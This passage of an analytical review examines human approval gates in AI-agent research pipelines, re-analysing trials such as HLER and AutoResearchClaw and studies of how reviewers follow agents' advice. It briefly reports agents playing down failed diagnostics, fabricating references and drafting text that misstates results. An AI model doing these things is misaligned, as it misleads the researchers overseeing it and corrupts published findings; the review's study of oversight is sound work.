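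| Changes since the last approval | The agent dropped five small schools, leaving 209 of 214 |

The rejected alternatives matter because a reviewer who sees only the chosen option will tend to judge whether it is reasonable, and most options are. How much the choice changes the results shows how much time the decision deserves. At a design gate, the reviewer's page should give only the size of that change, and at release it should give the full estimates.

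The failed diagnostics should come straight from the code, because an agent may play them down, as HLER's early drafts did in the inflammation study. The last row protects against changes nobody asked about. The five small schools might matter little, but without that row a reviewer would have to find them in the code.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which should reduce its influence on them. Doing so would also make a gate more like the arrangement that worked better in health care. They suggest showing reviewers related changes together instead of asking them to approve each one. To protect reviewers' attention and skill, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

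They also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results in performance reviews.

The same method can test the one-page summary. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in a report written by AI agents and gave machine-learning researchers an hour to find them. One group had the report and the code, while the other also had saved checkpoints from the run and "audit agents" that could help them inspect it. A laboratory could similarly give the summary to one group of its own reviewers but not to another, and count the errors each group finds.

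Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built an interface to help reviewers decide which papers to look at in large machine-written collections. It maps papers by topic, shows which weaknesses often occur together, tracks how they change over time and highlights novel papers for closer reading. They demonstrated it on 103 papers from FARS in a case study, but did not test whether people using it find more errors.

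AIMC works on finished papers, so it can't show a reviewer the decision points in an ongoing run. It also takes its quality scores and lists of weaknesses from an AI reviewer. Most of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores barely distinguish them. If the AI reviewer misses a flaw such as the false zeros, the interface may direct people away from the study that most needs their attention.

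### What researchers want to keep

In November 2026, the AI research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many said they would gladly hand over data processing, coding and routine paperwork, but they wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. Ai2 also concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on.

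Some of the scientists worried about their own expertise. An early-career biologist was limiting AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing. The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they may have thought more about AI than most scientists.

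Scott Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, closely supervised Claude on a study of six broadband subsidy programmes. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) reports that the study took about two weeks and would once have taken a year with a research assistant. Claude assembled the data, ran the analysis and drafted text. Wallsten specified the questions, designs and comparison groups, and reviewed the results and design choices at each step, but read only some of the code.

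OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to repeat the regressions. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two were rounding errors. Codex used the data Claude had assembled, so a mistake in that data could have affected both sets of results, though Codex also checked substantial parts of the data construction against the written methods. Neither check would reveal a badly chosen comparison group. Catching that depended on Wallsten's judgment, and the evidence for his judgment is one person's account, which doesn't count the problems he missed.

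Two weeks on one report is also a much slower pace than 64 runs a day. Wallsten had years of experience in the field, and the assistant the agent replaced would have gained some by assembling the data. If research groups stop hiring assistants for that work, they will need another way to train people to staff their gates, such as having junior researchers clean and analyse some datasets by hand before they see the agent's version.

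## A 280-run test of gates in social science

The experiments on reviewers and on agents that ask for help each tested one part of a gate, while Zhu and colleagues compared whole pipelines. They ran versions of HLER 280 times on real social-science data and had experts grade the results. They counted 16 percent of runs with gates as failures, compared with 72 percent of runs without them. However, the two pipelines also ran code differently, and the gated one got credit in the scoring for studies that people refused to release.

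### The two pipelines

The June 2026 version of HLER divides the work among eight agents, and a central program keeps a record of the run. Three human gates interrupt the sequence:

1. The data audit agent lists the available variables, and the data profiling agent summarises them.
2. The question agent proposes research questions. At the first gate, a researcher chooses one.
3. The data construction agent builds the sample.
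4. The identification agent assesses the design. At the second gate, a researcher approves or rejects it.
5. The estimation agent fits the statistical models.
6. The drafting agent writes a manuscript, and the review agent criticises it and can request changes.
7. At the third gate, a researcher decides whether to release the study.

Steps 3 and 5 run deterministic R code, which always gives the same output for the same input. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the reasoning, such as proposing questions, criticising designs and interpreting results.

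The ungated pipeline used the same model and division of labour as the gated one, and the reasoning agents common to both had identical prompts. Each stage led straight to the next without a gate, and the model wrote its own code to build the sample and run the estimates. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a fair comparison because leading autonomous research systems also let a model run every stage.

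In the main trial, each pipeline ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs. UK Biobank holds health and lifestyle data on about 500,000 people. The China Health and Nutrition Survey has followed about 30,000 people since 1989, and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study covers about 20,000 adults aged 45 and over. The fourth dataset comes from population registers that officials in Liaoning, in north-east China, kept between about 1749 and 1909. The other 80 runs tested gates and deterministic code separately.

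Three economists or quantitative social scientists with PhD-level training rated all 280 runs without being told which pipeline had produced them. They gave each run a pass or a fail on three criteria, and the majority decided:

- Feasibility means that the dataset has the variables, structure and variation that the study needs.
- Identification credibility means that the study justifies its causal design and that the assumptions behind it are plausible.
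- Output consistency means that the text matches the estimates and the references are real.

The raters' average pairwise agreement was 0.67, compared with 0.30 on the same scale for the expert reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Using human raters also improves on HLER's first evaluation, which Zhu and Wang acknowledged was potentially circular because the same model wrote and scored the manuscripts.

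### Better results on every measure

| Runs out of 100 | Gates and deterministic code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 83 | 37 |
| Credible identification | 65 | 31 |
| Consistent output | 78 | 29 |
| Counted as failures | 16 | 72 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the three quality measures are not independent. Of the 72 ungated runs that failed, only 9 were feasible, 3 had credible identification and 1 had consistent output, so at least 59 failed on all three measures. A question that the data can't answer presumably ruins the design and the write-up as well.

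Only 37 percent of ungated runs passed the feasibility criterion, which is puzzling because 87 percent of HLER's questions in the earlier test were feasible before anyone chose among them, thanks to the data audit. Zhu and colleagues don't list the audit among the differences between the two pipelines, so most ungated runs should also have started with a feasible question. The new criterion is stricter, since it also covers sample size and whether the analysis can be carried out, and the model's own code may have made some runs fail despite a good question. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be rash to credit the question gate with the rise from 37 to 83 percent.

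The raters also assigned each failed run to its most serious fault.

| Most serious fault | Gates and deterministic code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 3 | 18 |
| Infeasible question | 4 | 17 |
| Invalid identification | 5 | 15 |
| Error in data handling or code | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 72 |

The first two rows account for 39 of the 72 ungated failures. A citation lookup could catch many of the fabricated references, and a number registry could catch some of the mismatches, so an ungated pipeline with those two checks would have been a stronger baseline.

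Zhu and colleagues take the last fault in the table as confirmation that deterministic code is reliable. But the ungated pipeline, where the model wrote the code, also had only one such failure. Coding errors may have been rare in both pipelines, or the raters may have missed them or considered another fault more serious. A rater is unlikely to notice an error like the 31 false zeros in a finished manuscript.

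### When a refusal counts as a success

The trial scored a run as a failure if the study that came out of it had at least one critical defect. If a researcher at a gate withheld a study because of a design flaw, the run counted as a success, as happened with the study of rural health insurance and inflammation.

In the gated pipeline, 35 runs failed on identification and 17 on feasibility, but only 16 runs counted as failures. So at least 19 of the runs that failed on identification were not counted. If Zhu and colleagues applied the rule as written, people must have withheld those runs.

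Between 35 and 74 of the gated runs were unsound. The number could be higher than 35 because a run with credible identification can still fail another criterion, and it can't be higher than 74 because the gated runs failed 74 times in total across the three criteria. It is probably closer to 35, since failures overlapped heavily in the ungated pipeline.

| Per 100 runs | Gates and deterministic code | Neither |
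|---|---|---|
| Unsound, whether released or not | at least 35 | 72 |
| Unsound and released | 16 | 72 |
| Sound | at most 65 | 28 |
| Unsound share of released studies | at least 20% | 72% |

The last row follows from the 19 withheld studies. If people released the other 81, the 16 unsound studies make up 20 percent of those released, and any further refusals would raise that share.

Comparing 16 with 72 percent measures containment, or how well a pipeline keeps bad studies from getting out. Comparing at least 35 with 72 percent measures how well it produces good studies. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a journal editor worried about a flood of false claims needs the first, while the county council that wants to know whether free bus travel works needs the second. A well-justified refusal leaves the council without an answer, though that is still better than a wrong one.

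HLER did better on both measures. The failure rate fell by 56 points, of which at most 37 came from having fewer unsound runs and at least 19 from withholding unsound studies.

Zhu and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that HLER is meant to keep unreliable claims from being released, and that not every run has to end in a paper. They also report the 35 percent openly and describe identification as the hardest criterion. HLER's purpose justifies measuring containment, but containment is easy to achieve if the loss of sound studies isn't counted. Discarding 78 percent of the ungated studies at random would leave about 16 unsound ones per 100 runs, the same as HLER, but only about 6 of the 28 sound ones.

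To judge HLER's gates on this point, we would need to know how many sound studies they blocked. Zhu and colleagues report neither that number nor the total number of withheld studies. The rating criteria apply to the studies and have no item for whether a refusal was justified. A mistaken refusal would presumably not count as a failure either, because the run produced no defective study.

The figures give a rough idea of how many unsound studies the gates stopped. If people withheld at least 19 of 35, they caught at least 54 percent. That is better than peer reviewers did in controlled trials, where they found a quarter to a third of planted flaws. But people at HLER's gates had up to three chances to stop each study, and had help from automatic diagnostics and an AI reviewer.

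### Gates or deterministic code?

The main trial changed both the human gates and the deterministic code, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from people. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what each one contributes. They tested all four combinations of gates and deterministic code 20 times each, half on the Chinese nutrition survey and half on the retirement survey.

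| Failed runs | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The ablation's results with both components and with neither are close to the main trial's results on the same two datasets, which were 18 and 68 percent respectively. The ablation therefore seems to be a fair small-scale version of the main trial.

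Zhu and colleagues conclude that gates and deterministic code appear to contribute independently. They give the proportions but no significance tests for the separate contributions. Fisher's exact test, which they used in the main trial, gives the following two-sided p-values:

| Component tested | Failures with it | Failures without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, with deterministic code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.48 |
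| Gates, with the model's own code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Gates, both kinds of code pooled | 13 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0.11 |
| Deterministic code, with and without gates pooled | 11 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0.012 |

When the cells are pooled, gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points (95 percent interval about −1 to 41), and deterministic code lowered it by 30 points (about 9 to 51). Gates may well help, and these results don't show that they matter less than the code, since the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. But the paper's subtitle is "Human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable", and the evidence for the human part of the package is much weaker than for the package as a whole.

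A larger ablation could settle the question. Detecting a fall from 35 to 20 percent with 80 percent power would take roughly 140 runs in each group. The model would cost only about a dollar a run, but people would have to staff the gates for 140 of the runs, and three experts would have to rate all 280.

HLER produces complete R code for every study so that a researcher can rerun the analysis on the original data. In *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, a Chinese news article, 苏 (2026) quotes Zhu as calling this step indispensable for reliable research and the key to avoiding hallucinations.

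The ablation also raises the possibility that the gates stopped some unsound studies from being released without making such studies any less common. The 35 percent failure rate for deterministic code alone includes every unsound study, because a pipeline with no gates can't withhold any. In the main trial, which also used gates, at least 35 percent of the runs were unsound.

That comparison is fragile, because the first figure comes from 20 runs on two datasets and has a 95 percent interval from about 15 to 59 percent. If Zhu and colleagues published the three quality measures for each cell of the ablation, readers could easily check it. The result is plausible in principle, since a person who refuses a bad design doesn't necessarily supply a good one. The gate at the question, where the researcher can ask for new candidates, is the most likely to improve a study.

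### Do gates and code reinforce each other?

Removing both the people at the gates and the deterministic code raised the failure rate by 50 points, more than the 40-point total from removing them one at a time (15 and 25 points). Zhu and colleagues read this as a tentative sign of complementarity, meaning that each component makes the other more useful.

In economics, two inputs are usually called complements if each is worth more when the other is present. Gates and deterministic code don't meet that definition here, because gates prevented 15 failures per 100 runs when the code was deterministic and 25 when it wasn't. This is what one would expect from partial substitutes, since the person at the gate doesn't have to catch mistakes that the deterministic code has already ruled out.

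The answer also depends on the scale. In relative terms, gates cut failures by 43 percent with deterministic code and by 36 percent without it, so the two seem to complement each other slightly. But the 10-point interaction has a standard error of about 21 points, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory, so it shouldn't influence decisions about whether to build gates, better code or both.

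### The Qing-dynasty registers

Zhu and colleagues expected HLER's safeguards to help most on data that differ from what the language model saw in training. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the training data, so the team used the number of PubMed search results for each dataset's name as a rough measure of how familiar the dataset was to the model.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures with gates and deterministic code | Failures with neither | Gap in points | Relative reduction |
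|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 12% | 64% | 52 | 81% |
| Nutrition survey | 15,772 | 16% | 72% | 56 | 78% |
| Retirement survey | 5,175 | 20% | 64% | 44 | 69% |
| Liaoning registers | 2 | 16% | 88% | 72 | 82% |

The registers have the largest gap, as the theory predicts, but the three modern datasets fit the theory less well. Among those three, the retirement survey has the fewest search results and also the smallest gap. Support for the prediction therefore comes from the registers alone, with 25 runs in each arm. Their gap is 21 points above the average of the other three, with a standard error of about 12, so chance could explain the difference.

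The relative reductions weaken the case further, since the safeguards removed 81 percent of the failures on the best-known dataset and 82 percent on the least-known one. The gap in percentage points is larger on the registers because the ungated pipeline failed more often there. That gap is still more useful than the relative reduction to a laboratory deciding where to assign its reviewers, because it is the number of bad studies the safeguards stop per 100 runs.

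PubMed is also an odd place to look for historical demography because it indexes mostly biomedical research, so papers on the Liaoning registers in history or economics journals would not show up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and probably gives too much weight to biomedical visibility, and they call the pattern suggestive. The registers may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to training data, since a human economist new to Qing household records would probably make mistakes with them too.

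### The raters and the people at the gates

The raters were not told which pipeline a run came from, but they could have worked it out in some cases. They evaluated gate decisions as well as manuscripts, and only the gated pipeline could end in a documented refusal, as at least 19 of its 100 runs did. Reading that a colleague had found a fatal flaw may also have made the raters more likely to fail the study. This would have made HLER's runs look worse on the three quality measures without raising the headline failure rate, because withheld studies didn't count towards it. Zhu and colleagues don't report asking the raters to guess the pipeline, which would have been a simple test of the blinding.

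The people at the gates could refuse a study for an unresolved problem of feasibility, identification or consistency, and the raters then graded the studies on the same three criteria. The trial therefore partly measures whether one group of experts agrees with another. Both groups could approve a false positive from a well-designed study, or a study with the 31 false zeros in its sample. Zhu and colleagues accept that passing their three criteria is necessary for a finding to replicate but doesn't guarantee it.

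Zhu and colleagues did not record how long each decision at the gates took, what the researchers looked at or how often two of them would have disagreed, and they don't identify who made the decisions. They reply that they tested a workflow built on ideas from behavioural science and make no claim about the psychology of the people in it. That is a reasonable description of the experiment, but another laboratory can't copy the gates without knowing whether each decision took two minutes or two hours, or whether the person deciding had spent years working with the same survey.

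A more recent trial gives a reason to worry about this missing information. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference use an AI coding agent to analyse observational data and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four analytic decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the participants did not know that its preference was random. They chose the option it favoured 86 percent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be 50 percent.

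The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, which had a smaller effect of 17 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A person can therefore make the last decision freely and still choose the recommendation that the agent's earlier advice led to. In HLER, that would make the identification gate more vulnerable than the publication gate.

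Reviewers' written reasons might not reveal an agent's influence on their decisions. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. HLER's log of gate decisions could likewise contain sensible explanations that came from the system under review.

An important difference between the two experiments is that both options in the coding-agent trial were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake. People may be much harder to persuade when a design is bad, and in HLER they did sometimes refuse. But many decisions in a study have two defensible options, and a gate adds little independent judgment if the person just approves whichever one the agent chose.

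### One model and one kind of opponent

All 280 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues expect the exact rates to vary with the model but the general pattern to hold. They also note that their four datasets include no experimental, text, network or qualitative data.

Other AI systems also have high failure rates without gates. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article reporting that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 papers from the Zurich project. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, a team found integrity defects in 84 percent of 135 papers by nine AI agents. Each project defined serious errors differently, so the percentages should not be used to rank the systems, but they do suggest that 72 percent is not the result of an unusually bad baseline.

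The mix of failures is more likely to change than the general pattern. If newer models invent fewer references and describe their results more accurately, these two kinds of failure, which occurred 39 times in the ungated runs, will become rarer without any gate, and the gap between the pipelines would shrink. The remaining failures would be mostly infeasible questions and invalid identification. At least 35 percent of HLER's own runs still failed on identification, even with a person reviewing the design.

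## How many gates, and at which stages

HLER's trial compared three gates with none, so it can't show whether two gates would have done as well or which of the three mattered most. *AutoResearchClaw* comes closest to testing the number and position of gates, with an experiment that ran one pipeline on seven schedules of human input.

### Seven schedules, ten topics

The pipeline has 23 stages, from setting the topic to checking citations. It ran once under each schedule on each of ten machine-learning topics. Papers received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

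| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Three fixed gates | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Six targeted stages | The same three, plus hypotheses, result analysis and drafting | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
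| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 43% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | Result analysis, drafting, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

The paper reports acceptance as a share of valid papers, which favors schedules where many topics never produce a valid paper. By that measure, late-only input ties with the three fixed gates, although it led to three accepted papers and the gates led to five. The last column gives acceptance as a share of all ten topics. The six targeted stages still rank first, but their lead over the three gates shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to 20, or two papers.

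*AutoResearchClaw* concludes that targeted input consistently beats both full autonomy and approval at every stage. It recommends three fixed gates as a less demanding compromise and states that only this schedule produced a valid paper on every topic, but its table shows that approval at every stage did too.

### What early and late advice repaired

Three of the six targeted stages come before the experiments and three come after, and two of the schedules each place gates in only one half. Early advice made studies feasible. On one topic, it cut a planned experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still end in an overstated paper, and the average score with early advice alone was barely higher than with no input.

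Late advice kept the conclusions in line with the measurements and made the papers state their limitations. It produced some of the strongest individual papers but only six valid ones, because by then advice can't supply results the experiments failed to produce.

The late-only schedule also gives an idea of how much the number of valid papers varies by chance. It is identical to a run with no input until the results are in, but it produced six valid papers, compared with eight from the runs with no input. This difference is probably chance, because most invalid runs failed for lack of usable results.

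### Why would more approvals lower the score?

The all-stage schedule included the six targeted stages, and both schedules used the same messages at those stages. The all-stage runs should therefore have had all the advice that the targeted runs had, plus approvals at the other 17 stages, yet they scored about two points lower. *AutoResearchClaw* states that the extra approvals "add noise without information", but it doesn't show how a message that merely approves a stage could lower the score that much.

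The high score may be the one that needs explaining. Early advice alone added 0.25 points to the score with no input, and late advice alone added 1.05. If the two effects simply add up, all six messages should give

4.03 + 0.25 + 1.05 = 5.33,

which is close to the 5.19 of the all-stage runs. Early and late advice might reinforce each other, since checking claims does more good when there are sound results to describe, but then the all-stage runs should have benefited too. The targeted schedule also included smart pauses, where the system stops because it is uncertain, and these may have helped.

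Chance is another possible explanation. In the separate test of the number registry, the unattended pipeline averaged 5.62 counting only the best of three runs, compared with 4.03 for single runs here. If scores are roughly normal, the best of three should be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between runs on the same topic. A comparison of two schedules on eight topics would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points. This estimate is rough because it relies on comparing the two tests directly, which the paper warns against.

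Targeted input scored 3.21 points higher than no input and 2.16 points higher than approval at every stage, with each comparison limited to topics that both schedules completed. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one could more easily be, especially since targeted input was the best of seven schedules and luck tends to inflate the top score. The other six schedules are within 1.2 points of each other, so we can't rank them from this experiment.

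It is unclear how many interventions the winning schedule used. The table in *AutoResearchClaw* lists 6 for the targeted schedule and 23 for approval at every stage, but the text gives 19 and 29. Smart pauses might account for the 13 extra interventions in the targeted runs. If so, the paper's best result came from 19 interventions, and the difference from approving every stage is much smaller than the table suggests.

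The schedule with pauses at phase boundaries is better evidence that position matters, because it involved more human input than the three fixed gates but led to fewer accepted papers. If the pauses come at the end of each of the pipeline's eight phases, only the one after the hypotheses coincides with a targeted stage. However, average quality differed by only 0.17 points.

### Scripted advice and an unnamed grader

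The "human" input came from scripted expert messages, so the experiment measures how much good advice helps at a given stage, not what a live person at a gate would contribute.

Because the reviewers' responses were scripted, the experiment also couldn't detect approval fatigue, which is the best reason to expect 23 gates to work worse than six. With live reviewers, approval at every stage might do even worse, or it might do better if one of them noticed a problem that the script didn't include.

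*AutoResearchClaw* doesn't say who or what scored the papers in this comparison. For one topic, T10, it attributes the scores to the pipeline's own final quality review. If the other scores came from that review too, the pipeline scored its own papers. Four of the schedules also included human input at the review stage, so that input could have raised a score without improving the paper.

Another test in *AutoResearchClaw* has a clearer grading procedure. Two AI reviewers separately graded the experiments on 25 topics against a detailed rubric, and a further review settled their larger disagreements. Targeted human input raised the overall score from 0.596 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came from the analysis of results, which rose from 0.442 to 0.523, while the score for running the code hardly changed (0.562 to 0.578). The rubric doesn't measure writing quality, so it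 may understate the benefit. Still, this 9 percent improvement is much smaller than the rise in accepted papers from two to seven.

Running the pipeline three times and keeping the highest-scoring paper gave a higher average score than any schedule except the targeted one, and each run costs only $3 to $15. However, this approach led to only three accepted papers, and choosing by score favours whatever features the grader rates highly. In a causal study, selecting runs this way would also mean searching for a favourable result.

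### HLER's formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues approach the question mathematically. Their paper on HLER includes a model of how a researcher should divide attention between a gate at one particular stage and general oversight of the whole workflow. The total effort for each stage is 1. A share λ goes to the gate and the rest, 1 − λ, to general oversight. The best share is

λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χ n ψA / ψZ),

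or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The symbols mean the following:

- ψA is the productivity of effort at the gate.
- ψZ is the productivity of general oversight.
- n is the number of candidate outputs that the agent produces at this stage before it picks the best, such as eight candidate questions.
- χ describes how similar the candidates are in quality. The model draws their quality from a Fréchet distribution, which has a long upper tail. With a low χ, a few candidates are far better than the rest, and with a high χ they are all much alike.

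The formula comes from an equation for the quality Q of the stage's output:

ln Q = constant + ψZ(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−ψA λ).

General oversight raises quality through the middle term. The last term is a "coordination burden", the quality lost because someone has to sort and combine the candidates, and only the gate reduces it. Moving a little effort from general oversight to the gate lowers quality by ψZ and raises it by χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) per unit of effort moved. The best share of effort for the gate is where this loss and gain are equal.

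Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are invented.

| ψA | ψZ | χ | n | χ n ψA / ψZ | Best share for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The gate should get a little over half of the effort with three candidates and 85 percent with ten. Doubling the gate's productivity lowers its share from 55 to 36 percent, because a more productive gate needs less time. In the last row, the gate is so unproductive that it should get no effort, which is the case whenever χ n ψA is no larger than ψZ.

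Zhu and colleagues describe spending nothing on the gate as full automation, and take this case as evidence that their framework doesn't always favour gates. In the model, though, a researcher who does this still spends the whole budget on general oversight. The equation doesn't include the option of leaving the pipeline alone, so it can't show when that would be best.

Several of the model's other results also follow directly from its assumptions. More candidates call for more gating because, in the model, the burden is proportional to n and only the gate can reduce it. The effect of χ is even more questionable. The model assumes that candidates of similar quality are harder to coordinate, but choosing wrongly among near-equals does little harm, so one could just as well assume the opposite. If the burden were n/χ instead of χn, greater similarity would lower the gate's share. Zhu and colleagues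 report that more general versions leave their conclusions unchanged, but those versions still multiply the burden by χ.

Familiarity with the data doesn't change the best way to divide the researcher's effort, because it multiplies quality by the same factor for every division. The Qing-dynasty registers were meant to test the prediction that gates help most on unfamiliar data. That prediction holds only if we also assume that a run fails when its quality falls below a threshold. Even with that assumption, gates don't help when the data are so unfamiliar that gated runs fall below the threshold too.

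The model's biggest limitation for someone designing a pipeline is that it gives every stage its own full unit of effort. A real reviewer has one working day for all the stages, so time spent at the question gate leaves less for release. Without a shared limit on effort, the model can't be used to decide how many gates to build or which stages to leave without one, so it doesn't explain why HLER has three. It also leaves out the chance that the reviewer misses an error or rejects a sound study. The earlier rule for pauses is cruder, but it allows a comparison between stages. Limited review hours should go where p × d × L (the chance of a mistake times the chance of noticing it times the harm it would do) is largest per hour.

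### People at the decisions that are costly to reverse

In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a system that develops economic theory, where no program can check whether a finished model is right. They argue that human attention is scarce and should go to the decisions that would be hardest to reverse later.

The main example is the equilibrium concept, the rule that defines a stable outcome when everyone in the model responds to everyone else. It determines what every later proposition and proof means, so a wrong choice invalidates all of them, whereas an overstated interpretation can be corrected in place at any time. The system therefore has several scheduled human reviews, but the equilibrium concept is the only modelling choice with an unconditional hard stop.

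Nine automatic checks, which the paper calls gates, test for particular faults, such as an unrealistic premise or a gap in a proof. Each gate is a language model, so a pass means only that it didn't detect the fault it tests for. A negative verdict pauses the run, and the researcher can accept the recommended return to an earlier stage, override it with a written reason, edit the output or end the run.

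Zhu and colleagues tested the system on five tasks. For each one, the same AI model also wrote a paper in an ordinary session without the workflow. An AI model and a human economist scored the ten manuscripts without knowing which ones came from the workflow. They rated failures from 0 to 3, where lower is better, and usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Task | Failures, with workflow | Failures, without | Usefulness, with workflow | Usefulness, without |
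|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Drug procurement | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition and the economy | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition labels | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Food systems | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Both evaluators preferred the workflow's paper on every task except human capital. This is weak evidence, because there were only five tasks and the economist knew the researchers. If the two ways of working were equally good, one or the other would still win at least four of the five tasks about 38 percent of the time.

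The large gain on nutrition labels came from a task with a planted error. The prompt described the American candy market as a monopoly, and the agent accepted this in the ordinary session. In the workflow, an automatic check rejected the premise, the researcher agreed, and the agent rebuilt the model around two competing firms. In the new model, the firms' price changes offset two thirds of the predicted shift towards healthier products. Without this task, the average gain in usefulness falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points.

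On human capital, the ordinary session kept a richer account of how school quality, credit and migration barriers interact. The workflow reduced this to a neater model that still had an inconsistent threshold. The automatic checks flagged the risky assumptions, but the decisive errors remained. Before the blind scoring, Zhu and colleagues had themselves preferred the more polished manuscript.

None of this tests the rule about costly decisions. The corrections the paper describes began with automatic checks, numerical analysis or a search for counterexamples, and the paper attributes none of them to the hard stop on the equilibrium concept. The workflow also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the model's usage allowance as the ordinary session and received more expert attention. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary session several attempts and as much of a researcher's time.

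The rule is still appealing, but it needs some adjustment for empirical studies by agents. HLER's runs are so quick and cheap that most analytic choices are now easy to reverse. Dropping the 31 schools after the first estimate, for example, would take minutes. But once the researcher has seen the estimate, or other people have used it after release, that can't be undone.

A decision that is hard to reverse may still not need a gate if the agent nearly always gets it right or the reviewer couldn't tell when it was wrong. Sun and colleagues sort their system's failures by visibility and fixability as well as severity, which comes closer to what a designer needs to know.

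### A "controlled study" that was a conference

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a "controlled study" of how automation affects the quality of scientific work. According to the paper, the best work came from meaningful collaboration between people and AI, and quality declined under full automation.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is a report by the organisers of an October 2025 conference where AI systems were the lead authors. The human co-authors chose how much to do themselves, rather than being assigned a level of automation, and then estimated the AI's share at four stages: hypotheses, experimental design, data analysis and writing.

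Bianchi and colleagues report the share of papers where AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage, and the share where it did more than half at every stage. These two thresholds divide the papers into three groups, and the difference between the two shares is the size of the middle group.

| AI's share of the work | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95 percent at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
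| More than half at every stage, but below 95 percent at one or more | 33.4% | 40.4% |
| Half or less at one or more stages | 43.3% | 44.7% |

Of the 253 complete submissions, about 59 were almost entirely the work of AI. About seven of those (12 percent) were accepted, compared with about 21 percent of the rest. The gap could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.1). It could also arise because people who leave everything to an agent may care less about the paper.

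Papers where people did a minority of the work at every stage (the middle row) were over-represented among those accepted, while papers with a mostly human stage were accepted at about the average rate. If the pattern is real, it suggests that some human input helps but a large amount adds little. But acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality here, because three AI reviewers eliminated more than two-thirds of the complete submissions before a human expert saw any, and the reviewers' average scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.2 on a six-point scale.

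The Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) quotes David Powers, a computer scientist who attended the conference and recorded figures from the organisers' slides on how people and AI divided the work. AI did nearly all the work on hypotheses in less than a third of submissions, on data analysis in almost half, and on writing in more than half. People evidently preferred to keep the early decisions, though this doesn't show that their input was most useful there.

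Researchers could look for such a link using Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025), a public page designed to list every paper's review scores and its level of automation at each of the four stages. They could test whether human work on the hypotheses predicts a better score than human work on the data does. But this would measure the amount of human work rather than the presence of a gate, because a person who contributed less than 5 percent at every stage might have approved all four stages or none.
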